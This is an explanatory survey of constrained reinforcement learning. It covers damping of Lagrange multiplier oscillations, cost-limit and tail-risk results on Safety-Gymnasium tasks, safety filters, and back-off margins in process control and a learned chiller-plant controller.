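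The controller's settings also depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the optimal multiplier is ten times as large, and the controller behaves as if its constants were a tenth of their size. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. In their example, training then looked nearly the same with rewards ten times larger or smaller.

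Later assessments of PID control are less favorable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID control often fails to outperform the ordinary update in practice, citing a 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues. PID control also gives the designer more constants to tune.

### Optimistic updates

Moskovitz and colleagues change the updates of both the policy and the multiplier. Their method, ReLOAD, replaces each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This adds the latest change to the current gradient, on the assumption that the trend will continue. Optimization theorists call this an optimistic update.

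Overshoot occurs in a simple game where one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps. With optimistic steps of the same size, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier update optimistic is not enough in general for the last iterate to converge, although it would let the designer leave the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. An optimistic multiplier update is the same as proportional-integral control with K_P = K_I. In the game above, it adds roughly enough damping to cancel the outward drift, so the players circle the solution without reaching it. If the policy and multiplier updates are both optimistic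 and the steps are small enough, the last iterate converges to an optimal policy and multiplier. The proof covers the problem in terms of occupancy measures, where it is convex, and does not extend to neural networks.

In experiments with neural networks, ReLOAD greatly reduced the oscillations. In one task, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls but may spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. Under the ordinary method, it alternated between exceeding the limit to catch balls on the left and ignoring those balls. With ReLOAD, it waited on the right until the last moment, then crossed over and caught the ball within the limit. The walking robot with the height limit learned to move forward on its knees.

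The researchers also chose five robot-control tasks in which ordinary training oscillates. They scored each agent by its reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, and repeated each experiment eight times. ReLOAD ended training with a higher average score than the ordinary method, PID control, and training with a fixed multiplier set to its estimated optimum.

Oscillation is rare when the limit is extreme. If the courier's limit were 10, the lowest cost possible, the multiplier could never fall. With α = 0.004, it would rise from 0 to 0.12 to 0.24 and stay there, and the courier would take the slow route from the third round on. With a limit of 40, the multiplier would never rise above zero. Oscillation requires a limit between these extremes, so that both safe and unsafe policies are possible. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in the Real-World RL Suite, an established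 set of benchmark tasks, had been set to extreme values to avoid oscillation. A method that is stable on those tasks may still oscillate under a more moderate limit.

### Estimating the disturbance

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The method treats everything besides the multiplier that affects the cost, such as policy changes and sampling noise, as a single disturbance. A short calculation called an observer runs alongside training and estimates the disturbance from recent costs, and the method adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The ordinary update and PID control are both special cases of this method.

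ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly toward d. If the courier starts at a steady cost of 40, the target after t updates is

25 + 15(1 + ct)e^(−ct),

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the target is about 36 after 10 updates and 25.6 after 50. The method therefore tolerates violations early in training in return for a smoother approach to the limit.

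The researchers tested ADRC on 12 tasks, the same four for each of three simulated robots, under a limit of 25. They paired each way of setting the multiplier with four reinforcement learning algorithms and ran every combination five times. The table shows the results for one of those algorithms, PPO, on four of the tasks, averaged over all of training.

| Task | Episodes over the limit: ordinary | PID | ADRC | Average cost: ordinary | PID | ADRC |
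|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% | 85% | 50% | 84 | 69 | 34 |
| Car, circle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 34 | 31 | 19 |
| Race car, goal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 54 | 49 | 30 |
| Race car, push | 58% | 71% | 47% | 36 | 50 | 29 |

ADRC did best on all four tasks, although its average cost was still over the limit on three of them. On two tasks, PID control led to more episodes over the limit than the ordinary update did, which supports the doubts about PID control's reliability. The share of episodes over the limit is a stricter measure than the CMDP's constraint, which limits only expected cost.

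The paper's headline result is that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%. That figure matches a comparison with PID control on the race car's goal task, where the best of several settings lowered the share of episodes over the limit from 79% to 20%. In the main results for the same task, the share fell by about a third. The gains were sometimes negligible with other algorithms. On the car's button task, the DDPG algorithm exceeded the limit in about 99% of episodes with either method.

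Some of the improvement comes from slack. In the setting with the 74% reduction, the average cost was 15, far below the limit of 25. On a task with a hopping robot, combining ADRC with an algorithm called TRPO cut the share of episodes over the limit from 39% to 1%, but it also halved the average cost to 12 and lowered the reward by 25%. A designer could have achieved part of this result by tightening the limit, so a fair test of damping would compare methods at the same average cost.

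### A multiplier for every state

Oscillation is harder to control if the limit applies in every state instead of on average. Each state then needs its own multiplier, and since a robot can be in infinitely many states, a neural network has to estimate the multipliers. When training raises the penalty near an obstacle, the network may also raise it in safe places nearby. As the policy changes and the robot visits other places, the network can also lose penalties that are still needed.

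Zhang, Yang and colleagues stabilize such a network in two ways. They add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. For the courier, a penalty of this kind would add the same friction as a proportional term. They also calculate what each multiplier should be after the update,

target = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the violation expected from state x onward and ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. They then train the network to match these targets. The usual method adjusts the network's parameters directly in the direction of the violation, which can change the multipliers by the wrong amounts. The weight ρ grows by 1% at a time while violations remain too large, up to a fixed maximum.

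The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy training settles on is optimal and within the limits. The proof assumes that reward is concave and violation convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent every function exactly. Deep reinforcement learning rarely satisfies these conditions, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

The researchers ran the method, called SAC-ALaM, five times on each of eight simulated tasks and compared it with seven others, including PID control, a single multiplier, and an earlier multiplier network without the stabilizing changes. SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost. The single multiplier and the earlier network oscillated strongly, while PID control reduced the oscillations but often lowered the reward. The oscillations increased when the researchers kept the squared penalty but updated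 the network in the usual way.

The learned multipliers also made physical sense. They rose around each obstacle as a robot moved faster and needed more room to brake. The earlier network assigned a high risk almost everywhere at high speed.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) does without a multiplier. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state that the agent observes, and imposes a large penalty once the budget is used up. The agent can then learn to be more careful as its budget runs low. This removes the feedback loop between policy and multiplier, but it also changes the problem, because the limit now applies to every run instead of to the average. The theory calls for an infinite penalty, so in practice the designer has to choose a finite one.

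### A margin for the swings

Damping makes the path to the limit smoother without moving the limit. With PID control, the courier still ends up at a fast share of 50% and a cost of 25, and ReLOAD converges to the same policy. In the simplified model of training that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analyze, the cost also approaches d, to within a tracking error that depends on how fast the disturbance changes. They show that if the target is set below d by more than this error, the cost eventually stays within the limit. Better damping therefore reduces the margin needed.

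Suppose that late in training the courier's cost still swings 6 points above and below its target. A target of 19 keeps the peaks at 25 and lowers the average reward by 0.8 per trip. If the swings shrink to 1 point, the employer can raise the target to 24, which reduces the lost reward to 0.13 per trip.

A margin is a poor substitute for damping. If the courier who keeps switching between routes trains with a limit of 20, the multiplier settles into a cycle of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.16. The courier then takes the fast route every third round instead of every second, but each of those rounds still has a cost of 40.

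A temporary margin is justified when violations during training do real harm, for example when a courier learns on public streets or a robot learns among people. The designer can measure the swings and reduce the margin as the swings get smaller. ADRC's loose early target would be a mistake here, because it permits the most violations at the start, when the policy is least reliable.

In a simulator, violations during training harm nobody, so the margin only has to protect against deploying a policy from the wrong point in a swing. The designer can often avoid that risk by training until the swings stop or by choosing among saved policies. But the highest-reward policy that appears to comply is subject to the optimizer's curse, so the designer needs to test it again on new episodes. Once the swings stop, only errors in the cost estimate or changes after deployment can justify a margin.

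## How close trained policies sit to the limit in simulators

Once the swings stop, the boundary theorem predicts an average cost right at the limit in any task where the limit rules out the highest reward. Policies trained in simulators often end up above or below it. On one common navigation task, some methods finish well below the limit and others at about twice the limit. The average can also hide a small share of episodes with very high cost.

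### The tasks and the usual limit

Most of the evidence comes from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a small robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. At each step, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each type of violation. The task names give the robot, the task and the difficulty, so PointGoal2 has the same robot and task as PointGoal1 but more hazards. In the locomotion tasks, simulated robots such as HalfCheetah and Hopper run as fast as they can and incur a cost of 1 at each step when they exceed a speed limit.

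An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and researchers usually limit the average total cost to 25 per episode. A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of a full episode in violation. The same limit applies to running too fast and to driving through a danger zone, so it is not an estimate of tolerable harm.

### A method that heads for the limit

Fan and colleagues designed a training method, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), that makes policies use the whole limit. Each update is the sum of a tangential term and a boundary-attraction term:

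tangential term = g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

attraction term = −η (C − d) g_c / ‖g_c‖

Here g_r and g_c are the gradients of reward and cost, C is the policy's current expected cost, and η is a weight the designer chooses. The tangential term is the reward gradient without the part that would change the cost, so a small step along it raises reward and leaves the cost unchanged. The attraction term moves the cost toward d from either side, more strongly the farther the cost is from d.

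If the courier controls only the share of fast trips, the tangential term is zero, because any change in the share also changes the cost. At a cost of 13, only the attraction term moves the courier toward 25. If the courier could also earn more by setting out earlier, without adding risk, the tangential term would make the start earlier without changing the mix of routes.

Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit if the gradients and the cost are known exactly and some regularity conditions hold. The proof does not cover the practical version, which estimates these quantities from samples. The attraction term can also lower the score when the limit does not bind. For example, with a strong KL penalty, the courier did best at a cost of 17. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero and leave the cost there, but BSPG would push it up to 25.

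On PointGoal1, BSPG earned a higher reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost near the limit, while the costs of the other two settled well below it. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost, depending on whether the policy is within the limit. ESPO combines the reward and cost gradients according to how far they conflict.

A single task can show that the method works there, but not that it works in general or that excess caution is the usual problem. Fan and colleagues do not report how many training runs the comparison covers, and they measure only average cost. They say that the results do not imply a general ranking.

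### Average costs above the limit

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found the opposite problem on the same task. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. Three were general-purpose algorithms combined with a Lagrange multiplier (SAC, TRPO and PPO), and two were designed for constrained problems (CPO and FOCOPS). They ran each final policy for 100 new episodes without randomness in its actions. The last column gives the average cost of the ten worst episodes (the CVaR at 10%).

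| Task | Method | Training runs | Reward | Average cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
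| PointButton1 | TRPO | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst 10% of episodes had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Only CPO met the limit on average, and its reward was about a ninth of what the best methods achieved. The other policies' high average costs partly explain the high costs in their worst episodes. A later test on PointPush1 shows more clearly how a low average can hide high-cost episodes. SAC with a multiplier had an average cost of 8 there, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 76.

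Some of the excess may arise because the algorithms learn from discounted costs and partly random actions but are tested on total undiscounted costs without the randomness. Oscillation may also contribute, because Tetteh and Fleming tested only the final policy of each run.

### Stronger constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the limit. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is at most 25. They did 38 training runs with four kinds of stronger constraint, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1.

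| Constraint | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility model | A learned model predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and training puts safety first where it cannot | 13 |
| Remaining budget | As in Sauté RL, the robot observes its remaining budget | 4 |
| Tail-driven multiplier | The multiplier responds to the spread or the worst of the last ten episodes instead of the average | 12 |
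| Tail-predicting critic | A learned model predicts the range of future costs for each action, and training penalizes the upper end | 9 |

None of the penalty settings worked. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell toward zero, while cost in the worst 10% of PointGoal1 episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, reward stayed near zero at every setting, and cost in the worst 10% of episodes was 8 to 17 times the limit. Policies kept a high reward only when the penalty multiplier was close to zero, and their average cost was then far above 25.

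The single SAC run on PointGoal2 earned zero reward but still had a high cost, 89% of which came from its worst ten episodes. Tetteh and Fleming also found that in the navigation episodes with the highest cost, violations build up over much of the episode. A robot that has learned to avoid moving probably incurs little cost in most layouts, but incurs it at every step if it comes to rest in a hazard.

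Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards are where the robot has to go, so a penalty that discourages dangerous actions also discourages useful ones, but they note that their experiments do not isolate the cause. Each of the 38 runs used a different configuration or task and only one random seed, so a single failure is weak evidence, but failure across four different approaches is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the approaches also had a weak signal to learn from, such as the worst tenth of ten episodes, which is a single episode.

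### Safe tails under a speed limit

Tetteh and Fleming got very different results on locomotion tasks with OQ-SAC, which penalizes the worst quarter of predicted costs and, while collecting data, favors actions that might turn out better than expected. The designer sets a fixed multiplier for each task. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The other Walker2d run had a tail cost of 28.3.

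On HalfCheetah and Hopper, they also trained the ordinary methods with a lower internal limit of 10 or 5 and tested the result against 25, a margin of 15 or 20 points. In the table, rows with a margin show the tail-safe policy with the highest reward, while the other rows show averages over training runs, whether or not the runs were tail-safe.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah worst 10% | Hopper reward | Hopper worst 10% |
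|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, penalizing average cost | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
| SAC, limit 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| SAC with a margin | 1,693 | Within 25 | 1,000 | Within 25 |
| PPO, limit 25 | 3,146 | 581 | 517 | 18 |
| PPO with a margin | None tail-safe | – | 1,319 | Within 25 |

The rows with a margin come from one training run per setting and the others from three, so small differences mean little. SAC's rewards at the full limit on HalfCheetah, for example, had a standard deviation of 2,757 across three runs. Even so, margins produced safe tails in three of the four cases, and on Hopper they did not clearly reduce reward.

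OQ-SAC's special features were not necessary for tail safety. It remained tail-safe on both tasks when it penalized average cost instead of tail cost, and also when the researchers turned off the exploratory shift in its actions. On Ant, SAC with an ordinary multiplier and the full limit earned more reward than OQ-SAC (2,909 against 2,656), and its worst 10% of episodes had a cost of only 6.1.

But OQ-SAC also failed on all four navigation tasks in the comparison, as did SAC and PPO. The average reward never exceeded 8, and the tail cost ranged from 76 to 475.

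### Safe episodes that earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a policy can have a safe tail and a good reward only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. To check this, they ran several OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, every episode stayed within the limit, and the median reward was 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% of episodes stayed within the limit, and their median reward was 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward.

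They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each number.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the limit | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, the robot stayed within the limit less often and the tail of episodes far over it grew, but episodes within the limit earned as much reward as the others. The run with two hazards was an exception, with the most episodes within the limit but also a tail of episodes far over it, and it earned no reward.

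The tail was unsafe at every number of hazards tested, so the experiment does not show where control becomes possible. The researchers kept the penalty multiplier at 0.06 throughout, and a heavier penalty might have made the tail safe with one hazard.

The comparison between locomotion and navigation has a more basic weakness. All the successes are in one group of tasks and all the failures are in the other, and the groups differ in much more than how often safe episodes are rewarding. For instance, the robot controls its speed directly in locomotion, while each navigation episode has a new layout. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of task type from that of cost structure. Their tail estimates also come from ten episodes per policy and usually three training runs.

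### A reward for staying inside

Penalty methods usually start to act only once a policy has broken the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose IP3O, which also rewards the policy for being below the limit. If x is the excess over the limit, the penalty is η times

x if x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) if x < 0.

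Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a reward. This reward levels off at ηα, so a policy gains almost nothing by going far below the limit. If the reward didn't level off, the agent might become so cautious that it never reached its goal.

In the courier example, with η = 1 and α = 0.5, the incentive lowers the best policy's cost from 25 to 24.0 and its reward by 0.13. With α = 5, the cost falls to 14.9 and the reward is 1.34 lower than without the incentive. In general, the slack is α × ln(η/λ*), where λ* is the shadow price, so the incentive works like a margin that shrinks when extra risk brings more reward.

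This conflicts with the paper's theorem that training with the penalty yields a solution to the original problem whenever η is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. The courier is a counterexample for any η above 0.133. Just below the limit, another point of slack adds almost η through the incentive and reduces reward by only 0.133, so the courier does better by stopping short of the limit.

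In experiments with a limit of 25, Hazra and colleagues chose a different α for each group of tasks. With α = 0.5 on locomotion tasks, IP3O stayed within the limit. FOCOPS and another method, PCPO, earned more reward on two of the robots but exceeded the limit. With α = 0.1 on navigation tasks, IP3O earned much more reward, especially when reaching goals, but often broke the limit. Lowering α to 0.1 on two locomotion tasks had the same effect, while raising it above 0.5 made little difference to safety. The designer therefore has to find the right amount of slack by trial and error.

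### Knowing how much is left

Sauté RL, which lets the agent observe its remaining budget, reduces the need for slack, but in one test the trained policies still used about 95% of the budget on average. Sootla and colleagues had the agent balance a double pendulum with a cost budget of 40 that applied to every episode. They tried six sizes of penalty for exceeding the budget. With each one, the average cost was about 38, and 95% of episodes stayed below 39.7.

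When the agent could not see its remaining budget but still faced the penalty, costs fell much further and performance dropped sharply. The policy had to be cautious in every episode because it could not respond to what it had already spent. Similarly, a courier with a monthly risk budget and a running total can take the fast route until little is left, but a courier without the total has to be careful all month.

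If a policy observes its budget, an operator can also change the limit after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from some episodes that went over budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 led to fewer violations. An operator could use such a policy to add a margin later, when better cost estimates are available.

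The method was less successful on a navigation task with a fixed danger zone near the goal. A few episodes exceeded the budget, and in a few others the robot gave up so much reward for safety that average reward fell below the ordinary methods'. None of Tetteh and Fleming's four runs with a remaining budget, on layouts that changed every episode, produced a safe tail.

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used a method called Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and loosens it during training. On six navigation tasks, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, which amounts to a temporary margin that shrinks from 15 to zero. This is the reverse of ADRC's target, which starts loose.

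Over five runs per task, Simmer combined with PID control earned about as much reward as PID control alone, and its total safety cost during training was generally lower. The combination learned more slowly because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. There was also still a burst of violations at the start. A lower starting limit makes the burst smaller, but an agent without a model of its environment has to take some unsafe actions to learn that they are unsafe.

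### Caution where the cost is uncertain

Many methods rely on a safety critic, a learned model that predicts the future cost of an action. Critics can underestimate costs, so some designers raise all the predictions. This can blur the difference between safe and dangerous actions, leaving the policy little to learn from. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) instead scales the correction by the critic's uncertainty and doubles it where the predicted cost is above average.

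On the CarGoal2 task, the new critic's estimates of how cost changes from place to place had an error of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for a standard critic and 1.95 for a uniformly cautious one. The gains in the final policies were smaller. On CarButton1, the policy trained with the new critic earned 16% more reward than the one trained with the uniformly cautious critic, but its average cost was 8% higher. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of about 40% in violations, matches a comparison on this task with an agent that had no safety constraint.

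The average cost of Bethell and colleagues' new method exceeded the task's threshold in four of six cases. On CarGoal2, for example, it was 5.05 with a threshold of 5. Their results therefore show more convincingly that the method removes unnecessary caution than that it stays within a limit.

### Training inside a safety filter

A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces any action that would make failure unavoidable. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward an agent can eventually achieve. Many researchers have assumed that filtering slows learning or lowers the final reward.

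A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the robot out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. Such a filter makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best filtered policy earns exactly as much reward as the best safe one. The designer can train it with an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

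The researchers tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five training runs for each method. In one task the car drives to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circles quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by a learned emergency maneuver, and allows the action if the car can still come to a safe stop. It had no violations in either task, even during training. The other filter uses a learned estimate of whether a state is safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or plain SAC.

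Neither filter reduced the final reward. On the goal task, both did as well as SAC, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter learned faster and reached a higher reward than the other methods, probably because it kept the car from wasting time on attempts that ended at the wall.

A filter of this kind leaves no slack at the physical boundary, because it lets the car go up to the last point from which it can stop. It depends on an accurate simulator and on stopping being safe, which it would not be for an aircraft or on a busy highway. The walls and pillars also stayed in the same place in every episode, which makes the task easier than Tetteh and Fleming's, where the learned feasibility models had to handle new layouts without a simulator to check their predictions. A designer without a reliable simulator would have to tighten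 the filter to allow for prediction errors, and Oh and colleagues do not measure how much reward that would lose.

### The price of slack

Building in slack loses little reward when a policy can earn nearly all of the available reward without incurring the cost that the limit allows. One would expect this under a speed limit, because even a robot that runs at double the permitted speed for 25 steps covers only about 2.5% more ground in an episode of 1,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, a designer could ask for an average cost of 5 instead of 25 and lose almost no reward with a method that already reaches zero cost.

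The amount of reward an agent gives up to stay safe depends on the training method as well as the task. On HalfCheetah, SAC with a margin earned a reward of 1,693, while a version of OQ-SAC earned 2,948 with zero constraint cost. Much of the apparent loss from safety there came from SAC's difficulty in finding a good safe policy. A designer who measures the loss with only one method may therefore overestimate it.

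Leaving slack means giving up a lot of reward when the safe policies that training can find do much less of the task. On CarButton2, with a threshold of 5, the standard safety critic was the only one of Bethell and colleagues' methods to stay below the threshold, with an average cost of 4.0. Its reward was 2.5, about two-thirds less than the 7.7 of the uncertainty-scaled critic, which had an average cost of 6.3. A designer in this position needs a good estimate of the harm before deciding on a margin.

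In Tetteh and Fleming's dense-hazard tasks, no tested policy had any slack in the tail, even those that gave up all their reward. Lowering the internal limit is useless if training cannot produce a policy that meets the original one. A better training method may still succeed, but until then the designer has to change the task, for example by removing hazards or adding a reliable filter, or decide not to deploy the robot.

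A designer can find out which case applies by training at several limits and recording the reward, the average cost and the cost of the worst episodes. Each limit needs several runs, because runs at the same limit can differ by more than the effect of the margin.

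## Margins in industrial plants, structures and organizations

A chemical plant often earns the most when it runs as hot, as fast or as full as its limits allow. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the most profitable steady operating point generally lies where several constraints meet. Disturbances would repeatedly push a plant at that point over its limits, so engineers run it some distance inside them, which they call the back-off.

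### Back-off in process control

*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes a well that sends gas and liquid to a separator, and a compressor that carries the gas away. An operator who wants maximum production opens the feed valve until something reaches its limit. That limit may be the well pressure, which must not fall below 170 bar because lower pressure could damage the reservoir, or the compressor's maximum speed. The first limit the plant reaches is its bottleneck. Skogestad recommends controlling the bottleneck tightly, with as little back-off as possible, to maximize throughput.

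Slack elsewhere in the plant can increase production. When the compressor is at full speed, gas builds up in the separator and the pressure rises above its normal 70 bar. In Skogestad's design, the controller starts to reduce the feed at 71 bar. A higher threshold would let the separator store more gas first, so a short disturbance might pass without loss of production.

The right amount of back-off depends on how the plant responds, how large the disturbances are and how well the controller counteracts them. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) describes an early method by Narraway and colleagues, who calculated the back-off from the largest disturbance they expected. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists three reasons for back-off besides disturbances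 in controllers that plan ahead using a model of the plant: the limits in the model may differ from the real ones, the model's predictions of the plant's behavior may be wrong, and the controller's estimate of the plant's current state may be inaccurate.

### Squeeze and shift

Engineers often reduce back-off by a method known as "squeeze and shift". They first improve the controller so that the variable near its limit fluctuates less, then move the set point, or target value, closer to the limit. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) choose the set point and the controller together so that the variables at their limits fluctuate as little as possible.

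Suppose a reactor must stay below 200°C and earns $10 more per hour for each degree hotter it runs. Its temperature varies around the set point with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the engineer accepts exceeding the limit 5% of the time. If the variation is normally distributed, the set point must be 1.645 × 4, or 6.6 degrees, below the limit. This gap is called the back-off. A better controller then cuts the standard deviation to 1 degree.

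| Controller | Set point | Time over the limit | Average excess when over | Extra earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 193.4°C | 5% | 1.7°C | – |
| New, same set point | 193.4°C | Almost none | – | $0 |
| New, partial shift | 197.0°C | 0.13% | 0.3°C | $36 |
| New, full shift | 198.4°C | 5% | 0.4°C | $49 |

With the full shift, the reactor exceeds the limit as often as before, but by less. Stopping the shift at 197 degrees gives up $14 per hour and cuts the time over the limit by a factor of almost 40.

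The reactor's back-off covers real movements of the temperature, whereas the courier's margin covered the employer's uncertainty about an average. A constant measurement error can defeat the back-off. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, the temperature is over the limit 13% of the time with the old controller. With the new controller and the set point fully shifted, it is over the limit 64% of the time, because the controller holds it very steadily at the wrong value. Even with a set point of 197 degrees, it is over the limit 16% of the time. An engineer who shifts the set point therefore needs a separate allowance for errors that better control does not reduce.

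### Back-offs found by simulation

The back-off calculated from a formula can be much larger than a plant needs. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) therefore multiplies the back-off from Cantelli's inequality by a factor between 0 and 1 that the designer tunes.

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation throughout. Its test case is a bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a natural food coloring. A neural network controls the light and the inflow of nitrate, and is rewarded mainly for the amount of product at the end of the batch. The nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass both have upper limits, and a batch complies only if it stays within both at every step.

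The method finds the back-offs in four steps.

1. Train a policy without any back-off and simulate many batches.
2. For each limit and each time step, measure how far a bad batch lies above the average one. This distance is the initial back-off.
3. Multiply the back-offs for each limit by a common factor, retrain the policy against the tightened limits and simulate it again.
4. Adjust the factors and repeat until the share of compliant batches is just high enough.

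The back-off can thus be larger at times when batches differ more. The search took at most 13 rounds. Petsagkourakis and colleagues tried the method once with known equations whose parameters were uncertain, and once with a statistical model fitted to only eight batches.

| Model of the plant | Target | Compliant without back-off | Compliant with back-off | Product without | Product with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
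| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Fitted to eight batches | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

Without back-off, the policies pushed the average batch up to the limits, so random variation pushed many batches past them. If the average batch sat at just one limit at one moment, about half the batches would exceed it. A batch with two limits and many time steps has more chances to fail.

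Back-off reduced the product by 2% in the first case and 11% in the second, though part of the lost product had come from breaking the limits.

Both results are slightly better than the target because the method also requires statistical confidence. To be 99% sure that at least 99% of batches comply, a designer who simulates 1,000 batches can accept at most two failures. For a 95% target at the same confidence, the limit is 34 failures, or 96.6% compliance.

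Repeated retraining is a strength because each test covers the policy the optimizer chose, as Thind and colleagues recommend. The search is still subject to the optimizer's curse, so the designer should test the final policy on new batches. The guarantee applies to a real bioreactor only if the simulation reproduces the real variation, which is doubtful for a model fitted to eight batches.

### A learned controller for cooling plants

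*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports tests of a learned controller, BCOOLER, on real chiller plants. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a provider of building-management systems, used it to run the plants that supplied cold water for air conditioning at a university and at a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, BCOOLER alternated from day to day with Trane's existing rule-based controller. After adjusting for the weather and the demand for cooling, they found that BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

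BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its own settings and 24 on sensor readings, such as water temperatures. It could check its settings directly, but it had to predict the readings. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted what each would do over the next 15 minutes. BCOOLER kept a combination only if, for each limit,

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

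It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar correction for uncertainty. Suppose the water must not be warmer than 45°F and the ten predictions average 44.2°F. If their standard deviation is 0.5°F, the combination passes at 44.7°F, but if it is 1°F, the combination fails at 45.2°F. The margin is therefore large where the networks' predictions differ widely, and it shrinks as the networks learn.

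One standard deviation is a modest margin. Even if the networks' disagreement captured the whole error and the errors were normally distributed, a combination that barely passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same error, which their disagreement doesn't reflect, so the margin is too small. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of the limits on sensor readings because no controller could rule them out.

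In one of the live experiments, BCOOLER stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The team had no time to run the system without its margin, so nobody knows how many violations the margin prevented. BCOOLER saved less energy when the weather was hot and demand was high. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the equipment was then close to full capacity, which left the controller fewer options.

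Some of the improvement came from running right at the 45°F limit, which applied to a main sensor in the supply pipe. Each chiller used its own sensor, which in some cases read 2 degrees higher, so a chiller set to 45 delivered water that the main sensor measured at 43. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the main reading to 45.

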